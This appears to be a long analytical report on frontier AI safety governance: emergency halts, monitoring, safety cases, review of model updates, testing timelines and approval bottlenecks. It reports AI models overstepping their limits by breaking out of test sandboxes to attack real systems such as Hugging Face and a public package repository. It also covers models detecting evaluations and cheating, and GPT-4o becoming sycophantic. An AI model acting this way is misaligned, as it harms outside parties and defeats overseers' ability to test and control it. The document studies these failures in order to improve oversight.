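By November, OpenAI could also centrally stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. If 1,000 copies of a model each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds, 180,000 in half an hour and 900,000 in two and a half hours. The faster halt is a large improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. If staff took half an hour to decide, the copies would take 180,000 actions before the order and up to 3,500 after it. This makes the automatic stop more important, and it is the part that failed in September.

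The monitoring overhead of roughly 20 percent applies to inference, running a model to produce output rather than adjusting its weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the overhead reflects internal research. OpenAI says it varies widely between workloads.

For a company with no spare computers, monitoring would extend a 60-day run to 72 days if inference made up all the computing, or to 68 days if it made up two-thirds. Unlike a pause, this delay is predictable, so the company can plan for it.

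### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documentation it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. Ideally, each document would qualify as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training.

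*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, sets out OpenAI's guidelines. The documentation covers three areas. For alignment, staff check the training data, correct scoring methods that reward the wrong behaviour, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. For containment, they protect the sandbox and the infrastructure around it, continually test both by attacking them, and keep records that nobody can alter. For monitoring, they need a system that catches known kinds of misbehaviour and automatically pauses a run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

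When the document is ready, a second person looks for flaws in its argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a head or vice-president of research. Any one of them can veto the run.

This arrangement is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group, whose objections OpenAI's leaders can overrule. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, independently of the others. With individual vetoes, they would stop the flawed run 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under a majority vote. But vetoes also block more safe runs. If each reviewer would wrongly object to a safe run 10 percent of the time, vetoes would block 27 percent of safe runs, and a majority vote about 3 percent. In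 practice, the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the benefit of the veto will be smaller.

The guidelines also make the senior leader of a run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and they make safety part of performance assessments. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. Staff must have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if they discover something that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, OpenAI expects developers to investigate the cause, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings.

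As OpenAI describes them, its guidelines require a time limit for answering alerts but don't say what the limit should be. They also don't specify how much evidence is enough, how often a continuing run needs a fresh review, or what would justify restarting a run after a veto. Without a standard for sufficient evidence, two companies could follow the same procedure and approve very different risks. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It was still putting the guidelines into practice internally when it published them.

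Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, agrees that safety assurance should begin at the start of development but raises a more basic objection, that its usual methods may not work for advanced AI. In these methods, engineers first define the boundaries of the system they are responsible for, then argue that it is safe under specified conditions and when people use it as intended.

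The July incident shows why this is difficult. An engineer assessing OpenAI's test would naturally have drawn the boundary around OpenAI's own computers, leaving out Hugging Face, which had no connection to the test. A model that looks for ways around its limits can also create conditions that nobody specified. Safety cases can still be useful despite these problems, but reviewers should also ask what happens if the model gets out, even when the argument is that it can't.

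### When the test is the hazard

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested to measure how dangerous they were. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) refers to recent cyber incidents at every major AI laboratory.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's September paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

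The testers were clearly partly at fault, because a model told that its targets are imaginary has some reason to attack them. But Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. In August, Axios had reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The September assessment makes that claim hard to accept without qualification.

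Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Testing a model's hacking ability may be more dangerous than an ordinary training task, even though the test is meant to establish whether training is safe. Testers choose a capable model, give it tools and instruct it to attack a target. They may also remove safeguards that would hide its full ability. If the isolation fails, a model that is already trying to break into computers could reach systems outside the test.

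Such tests therefore need a checkpoint of their own. Before each one, someone who did not build the test environment should confirm that it has no outside connection and have the authority to cancel the test. They should check the actual machines, because a setup can differ from its description, and repeat the check after any change. Staff should be ready to stop the test at any point. The check could take less than a day, and in the cases Anthropic described it would have had a good chance of revealing the connection.

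It also has to cover outside testers, whose environments may be less secure than the developer's. OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to its testing partners for high-risk evaluations. For a model that might be Critical in cybersecurity, it would be more appropriate to make such controls a condition of access.

### Weighing the cost against the results

OpenAI has not given a total figure for the time and resources these measures took. The two pauses lasted about 25 days combined, roughly a third of the time between the discovery of the July attack and the end of the second pause. They covered different work, and some research continued during the first, so the company did not lose a third of its output. But many workloads stayed paused for more than two weeks.

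Most of this went to repairing controls after they had failed. If a five-day review before a run reduced the chance of a 25-day stoppage by more than 20 percentage points, it would save time on average, even without counting any harm to outsiders. It is less certain that a review can do that, since OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its environments before September and the agent still found a gap.

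The best evidence of improvement is that OpenAI detected the September breach in 15 minutes, after taking about a week to learn of the July attack. But the two events were quite different, and faster detection of one is weak evidence about how many others the monitors missed. Kahn reports that Transluce, which later became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it when Kahn's article appeared.

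There is less evidence that the reviews themselves work. The September safety case helped OpenAI decide what to repair, but it had not prevented the breach. People also need time to follow a written procedure. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October that it moved from launch to launch too quickly to be careful enough. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

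Companies could get better evidence by deliberately testing their controls. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that a company's account of its control over AI should identify who is responsible, give dates and figures, and include "a stop that has been used or tested". OpenAI's 35 seconds is one such figure. McKee also wants companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it, which would make it easier to see whether reviews were falling behind.

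A developer could stage harmless breaches during real runs, without warning the staff on duty, and record how long each takes to detect and stop. If the monitors caught all 300 breaches in a test, the developer could be about 95 percent confident that the monitors would miss fewer than 1 percent of breaches of the same kind. A new model might still escape in a way nobody had thought to test, but the exercise would reveal a broken automatic stop before a model escaped.

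## Review of changes to a released product

A release review covers a product as it is at release. The company may later retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools, often without changing its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Repeating a full review for every change would be slow and often reveal little, but a company that reviews only models with new names can miss serious changes.

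### What counts as a new model

A released product includes the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation), the tools, the time the model may spend on a task, and the safeguards. Reviewers approve all of these together for a particular group of users.

A useful test is to treat a changed product as new for review purposes only if the evidence behind its last approval no longer applies. This can happen even when the weights are unchanged, and it does not depend on what the company calls the product.

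| Change | Do the weights change? | What the old evidence may no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained version | Yes | What the model can do and how it tends to behave |
| New system prompt | No | How it behaves |
| Web browsing or another tool | No | What it can reach, and who can feed it hidden instructions |
| Longer running time | No | Which tasks it can finish, and whether it keeps to its limits |
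| Customer fine-tuning | Yes, in the customer's copy | Whether it still refuses harmful requests |
| Release of the weights | Not until someone retrains them | Whether filters, monitoring and account bans protect anyone |

A retrained version can be a minor fix or a large change, and the amount of training is a poor guide to which. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 do use compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's legal duties for the result. The usual threshold is a modification that uses a third of the compute that went into the original model.

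A compute rule can miss customer fine-tuning that severely weakens a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Harmless training data also weakened the model's refusals, though less. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model therefore needs evidence about the versions they could make as well as its own.

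Editing a system prompt can change a product's behaviour within minutes. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed a change to the code that fed instructions to the bot. It said the change was live for 16 hours and the fault was independent of the underlying language model. A rule that required review only for new models would not have covered this change.

New tools can let a model act on what it knows. In its biology tests, OpenAI checks whether a model gives useful information to someone making a weapon and whether it can use tools itself, for example to order materials over the internet. A model without web access can do only the first. OpenAI also defines Critical ability in cybersecurity in terms of a model equipped with tools, and it described Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Adding those tools could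 therefore move a model above the threshold without any change to its weights.

A model that runs longer has more chances to succeed and more chances to do something its users did not want, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. A company can prepare for this by testing beyond the time limit it plans to offer. If staff have tested a model on 24-hour tasks and released it with a two-hour limit, they already have evidence for an eight-hour limit but not for a three-day one.

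Publishing the weights is the most drastic of these changes, because it cannot be undone and removes every safeguard that runs on the company's servers. OpenAI says its tests should reflect the access attackers will have, which for published weights means fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy stayed below the High threshold.

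### What OpenAI's rules cover

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives four examples of deployments and changes that require a review:

- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, including important agents that only employees use
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply
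- incremental updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

The third example is close to the test of whether old evidence still applies. It covers most of the changes in the table, if they are significant and relevant to one of the dangers the framework tracks.

That proviso excludes many harms, because OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm that builds up slowly and that the company could still reverse does not meet the last condition. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The framework also does not cover a chatbot that flatters users or encourages them to depend on it, however many people use it.

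Some of this has since returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which includes "harmful manipulation" among the risks. But OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand, so an update that made a model more manipulative might still reach users before anyone noticed.

The 2025 rules also exempt most derived models. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has found to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. This saves a lot of needless work, since a compressed copy of a weak model is usually no more dangerous than the original. But staff may have no reason to suspect such growth until they test for it, and the framework requires its standard tests only for models it already covers.

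OpenAI can fill that gap with the lighter tests its newer framework allows for updated models. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it also promises to reassess the risks and update its report if further training, a new integration or a serious incident has materially undermined the case for accepting those risks. The rewrite that Constantin reported may remove the 2025 list.

### Anthropic's and Google's wording

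Google DeepMind has narrowed its rule for reassessing later versions of a model. The September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* called for a further risk assessment if a new version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. The current edition (2026) calls for one only if Google DeepMind also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

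The addition narrows the rule, with some justification. A model that becomes much better at translating poetry meets the first condition, but reassessing its ability to help with weapons would waste time. However, staff must judge whether the old reasoning still holds before they have done the assessment that would best answer that question. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the new edition an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

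Google DeepMind reduces the problem by running a smaller check after a round of post-training. Staff look at the new version's origin, size and general test scores, and may run light versions of the tests for dangerous abilities. They compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment.

Suppose a company requires a full assessment whenever a model's score on a hacking test rises by at least 10 points. The model scores 50 at its last full assessment and then gets five updates, each of which raises the score by 4 points. If staff compare each version with the one before, no update requires an assessment, and the score reaches 70. If they compare each version with the last one they fully assessed, the third update requires an assessment, at a score of 62.

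Under its rule on extra analyses between Risk Reports, Anthropic also compares a newly released model with all those it has already analysed. A new tool for an old model does not clearly require an extra analysis, because the rule refers to deploying a model and to that model's capabilities.

Other parts of Anthropic's policy cover some of these changes after they are made. Anthropic promises to maintain the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures from them, usually in the next report. If it loosened a filter a week after one report, the public might not learn about it for months. OpenAI's wording deals most directly with changes that don't alter the weights, since it lists new features and the release of weights as reasons for a review.

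### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed several layers of review. It then found that the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

The problem began in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI combines several reward signals to score the model's responses. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new signal probably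 rewarded the model for giving them.

OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (made-up information presented as fact), but used them mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

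A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. But the measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ratings of this kind. A model trained that way will do well in such a test, so the result was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

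OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, were less satisfied. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, despite testers' vague unease about it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. If testers often have such doubts about harmless models, a company that held back a model whenever they did would release very little. OpenAI has not published how often such doubts prove right.

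As a middle course, OpenAI could have held the update for a few days while staff worked out what the testers were noticing. A basic test for sycophancy is easy to build. Staff ask the model the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and check whether the answer changes to match the user's opinion.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The first users therefore had the update for about five days before it was fully removed.

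The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's own account attributes the problem mainly to the reward signals. Both explanations could be right. Staff who had tested the retrained model under one system prompt could not assume it would behave the same way under another.

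OpenAI changed its launch rules in response. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and an A/B test looked good. It added sycophancy tests to the review and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. For some updates, it planned an extra trial with users who had volunteered to give feedback. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the update to be minor, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

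OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". That is true in terms of reach, since any update to ChatGPT's main model affects a huge number of people. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised nine days before the rollout began, would not have helped, because the update gave the model no new dangerous ability and the framework did not track sycophancy. The new rules are therefore part of OpenAI's ordinary launch process, which outsiders know much less about.

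### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

A company can avoid a rule that applies to "frontier models" by deciding that a model is not one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI repeated its promise to publish safety findings "with each frontier model release".

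Critics pointed to how much GPT-4.1 had improved on GPT-4o. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*, it scored 21.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80 percent of the time.

OpenAI gave a fuller reply in May, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with AI and was less intelligent than o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two days after GPT-4.1. He said the safety questions were substantial but different from those for a frontier model.

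Developers can reasonably skip the most expensive tests for dangerous abilities if staff have already tested a more capable model and found it acceptable, because a less capable one is unlikely to pose a new danger of that kind. But lower capability is a poor reason to publish nothing, because a less capable model can still have weaker safeguards.

OpenAI published safety results for GPT-4.1 in May, a month after developers got access. VentureBeat reports that the model scored 0.96 for resisting human-written jailbreaks but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, where GPT-4o-mini and o3 did better. Developers building products on GPT-4.1 in April would have wanted to know these scores. OpenAI could have included them in a one-page note at launch, along with the name of the stronger model whose review it was relying on.

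### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. Within days, anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app. Google published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, on 16 April, about three weeks after the release.

Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that an experimental release was a limited way to get feedback and improve a model before its full launch. She said Google would publish the model card when the model became generally available, and that the company had already tested the model for safety and tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

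If so, Google had reviewed the model and delayed only the publication. Outsiders could not check this at the time, and some experts still complained that the short card lacked detail. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping them.

A limited trial can justify a lighter review because fewer people can misuse the model and the company can withdraw it easily. Whether a trial really is limited depends on how many users it has and how well the company knows them, and a reviewer can't learn either from the word "experimental". Google DeepMind's 2026 framework now draws the line in a better place, requiring an assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment but allowing an exception for low-risk deployments, such as to a small number of trusted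 testers. A free public app would not fit that description. However, the rule concerns when Google DeepMind assesses a model, so it would not by itself have made the company publish a card sooner.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators face a similar problem. Manufacturers can improve diagnostic software by retraining it, but they may need official permission for each significant change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a way to avoid these repeated requests, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and two years later the FDA issued final guidance on them for devices that use AI.

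The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the method for making and testing each one, and the likely benefits and risks, including the combined effect of several changes. The method must specify the data, the retraining procedure, the tests and the scores a new version has to reach. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the method and keeps records.

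An invented example is a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. It catches 90 percent of strokes and clears 85 percent of healthy patients. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as neither figure drops when the retrained program is tested on a fixed set of scans.

A new version that scores 93 and 86 percent can go straight to hospitals, but one that scores 96 and 80 percent can't. Although it catches more strokes, it would send more healthy patients for needless treatment. The manufacturer needs a fresh review before the program can also look for tumours, because that is a new medical use. It also generally needs one to lower the required scores, since that would change the plan itself.

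This arrangement matches the effort to the size of the change and sets the standard before anyone knows the result. A company with a finished update and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that a disappointing score is good enough, and an FDA plan prevents this by committing the company to a standard in advance.

The comparison with general-purpose models breaks down because they have no single intended use. A stroke detector has one job, so testing on a fixed set of scans can show whether a new version does it better or worse. People use a chatbot to write programs, discuss their marriages and plan experiments, and retraining that improves one of these uses can damage another that nobody thought to test. Brain scans also aren't designed to defeat the software, whereas people who attack a chatbot change their methods when the model changes.

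The FDA is also independent of the manufacturer. A laboratory that wrote such a plan for itself could change it whenever it became inconvenient, unless a regulator or another outside body had to approve the change.

Advance approval would therefore suit some changes to AI products better than others. Reviewers could approve in advance stricter filters, new tools from a list of harmless ones, or a longer running time up to the limit they had tested. Each retrained model should still go through a fixed set of tests, including tests of behaviour the update was not supposed to affect. OpenAI already has part of such a plan in its record of foreseeable changes that could invalidate an approval. It would also need to specify which changes may go ahead without another review and what scores they must reach.

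A plan written in early 2025 would probably have allowed the GPT-4o update. The update did well on the measures OpenAI was using, and nobody would have set a required score for sycophancy when no launch test for it existed. To catch such a problem, a plan would need to suspend the advance approval when an experienced tester reports that something seems wrong, until staff find out what it is.

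## How a review becomes a bottleneck

Approving some changes in advance is attractive because full reviews take weeks, and several models may need one at the same time. A review becomes a bottleneck when models arrive almost as fast as reviewers can process them, so the wait for a review grows.

A review can be slow without being a bottleneck. If a company releases one model a year and reviews it for 60 days, the review delays only that model, and the delay may be worth it. Delay can even be the purpose of a rule. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a fingerprint of each snapshot's weights with an auditor. Employees could then use the snapshot only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed. The period would be ten days at first and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear only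 when many copies work together, take longer to find in more capable models.

Several snapshots can go through this waiting period at the same time. If a company files a new one every 30 days and each must wait 90 days, three are waiting at any time, but none waits longer than 90 days. Testers could still fall behind.

A review can also be quick because it examines little. If staff rerun last year's tests in an afternoon, the review will never hold up a release, but it may not find anything new.

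An outsider can't tell from release dates alone whether a delayed model is waiting for a review, failing one, or not good enough yet. For example, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), Google's chief executive had said the company's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June. It had still not appeared in early September, although Google kept releasing its faster, cheaper Flash models.

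A company can tell whether a review has become a bottleneck by timing the wait for it separately from the review itself. In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA, a Google Cloud research group that studies how organisations deliver software, recommends measuring how long changes wait for outside approval. If a laboratory's models wait longer each quarter for a review to start, but the reviews take the same amount of time, the laboratory has a bottleneck.

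### Why the wait grows so quickly

A standard formula for queues shows how this happens. Let *a* be the average number of models that arrive for review per day, and *m* the average number that one team can review per day. As long as *a* is smaller than *m*, the average time from arrival to clearance, in days, is

1/(m − a)

The figures below illustrate a hypothetical case in which models arrive at random, reviews average 30 days but vary widely in length, and one team reviews the models one at a time, in order.

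| Average gap between models | Share of the time reviewers are busy | Average time to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 33% | 45 days |
| 60 days | 50% | 60 days |
| 45 days | 67% | 90 days |
| 35 days | 86% | 210 days |
| 30 days or less | 100% | Grows without limit |

The average model waits 15 days for a 30-day review when a new model arrives every 90 days, and 180 days when one arrives every 35. Google's Flash models came out about 35 days apart, if the 106 days Fortune reported run from the first release to the fourth.

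When reviewers are this busy, a small cut in review time greatly shortens the time to clearance. If the team in the 35-day case cut its average review from 30 days to 25, the time to clearance would fall from 210 days to about 88.

The queue forms because arrivals and review times are irregular. If a model arrived exactly every 35 days and every review took exactly 30, no model would wait. If models arrived at random at the same average rate, but every review still took exactly 30 days, the average time to clearance would be 120 days. Laboratories plan their launches, so their queues should be shorter than those in the table. But one difficult model that needs a 90-day review can still delay the models behind it.

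A single review team could not keep up with the fastest developers. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that the model, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth in seven weeks. That is about one model every 12 days. If each review took 28 days, an average of 2.3 would be under way at any time, so Google would need to run at least three at once.

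Three teams would be the bare minimum. Under the same assumptions about randomness, a model would wait 23 days on average for a free team if there were three, but only four days if there were four. However, Google's new models belong to one family, so its reviewers can probably reuse some of their work.

### How long testers have had

A company with a launch date is unlikely to let a model wait in a queue for 180 days. It is more likely to shorten the review, which removes the queue but leaves less time to find problems. Most public evidence of pressure on reviews is therefore about short test periods.

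GPT-4, released in March 2023, had six months of testing. By April 2025, some testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some of those involved said the newer tests were less thorough. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that GPT-4's testers took two months to find dangerous capabilities. A one-week test might have missed them, although testers who already knew what to look for might have found them sooner.

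In May 2024, OpenAI's staff compressed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into a single week. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The Sun Journal reports that the employees expected the model to pass. They were dismayed that the company had treated its new safety rules as an afterthought.

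Outside testers have usually had between a few days and three weeks to test a model. The table draws on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled the figures with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them. SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for access or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
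| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
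| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier. GPT-4's six months covered the whole testing effort, so that figure can't be compared directly with one outside group's access. Developers also disclosed no duration for many other models.

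A testing period is most clearly too short when the tester cannot reach a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

By July 2026, some testers were complaining to Axios that they had days for testing where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models at all. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

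### More time does not guarantee a better test

Even a long test can be poor if the testers have too little access to the model. Axios reports that outside researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap. They reach the cap quickly and can't run large tests in the time they have.

Caps on testers' usage matter more as models take on longer tasks. Suppose a tester has eight days and wants to see how a model behaves on tasks that take it three days. One copy of the model can finish only two such tasks in that time. Fifty copies running in parallel could finish 100, so the usage cap might limit the tester more than the eight days do.

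More time also won't make up for a bad test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and detect when they are being evaluated. A tester learns little from six months of good behaviour if the model could detect throughout that it was being tested. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. Chan attributes the short testing periods and limited access to that lack of independence. Companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

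In late 2026 some outside testers got much more time. A team of six from Apollo Research began a four-month assignment inside OpenAI, announced on 16 November in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether any have happened while staff were using the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind them.

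Four months is far longer than any period in the table, but access is again the problem. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can still tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

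### Approval boards in ordinary software

Software companies faced a similar problem long before frontier AI. Many require a change advisory board, made up of managers and specialists from outside the development team, to approve changes before they go live. The board is supposed to prevent failures, but developers complain that it mostly causes delay.

*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) draws on more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations, collected between 2014 and 2017. Those that required outside approval released changes less often and took longer to put finished changes into use and to recover from failures. The proportion of changes that failed was no lower, according to the passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

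A follow-up survey, DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation had a formal outside approval process for significant changes. It again found no evidence that such a process reduced failures. The likely reason is that developers facing slow approval release their changes in large batches. A large batch is more likely to break something, and it makes it harder to tell which change was responsible.

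The 2.6 figure calls for caution because it is partly circular. The 2019 survey sorted companies into low and high performers using four measures: how often they released changes, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they recovered from failures, and how many changes failed. A slow approval process worsens the first two almost by definition. The finding about failures doesn't have this problem and is the more important of the two.

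Cause and effect could also run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after their software has caused trouble, so unreliable companies may end up with more boards. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish this from boards being ineffective. The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, which favours people already interested in modern methods. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate*, recommends the book but notes that surveys capture subjective perceptions. He would trust the results more if other teams confirmed them using different methods.

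Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has since provided some of that evidence from companies' own records. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none all year. Still, 3.8 percent of major changes caused incidents, compared with 1.6 percent of all changes. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better.

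A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, because staff may prepare more carefully when they know a board will review their work. Major changes are also riskier to begin with. The regulator found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents. Forrester's *The New Change Management* links effective change management with more reliable services, but finds no such benefit from sending every change to a board. These studies are evidence against making a distant committee approve everything, but not against review itself.

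This data is even weaker evidence about reviews of frontier models. Most of the failures these companies count are outages, which a good team can fix within an hour. Frontier developers are worried about rare, severe failures, and a review board that prevented one catastrophe but did nothing about ordinary outages would look worthless in this data.

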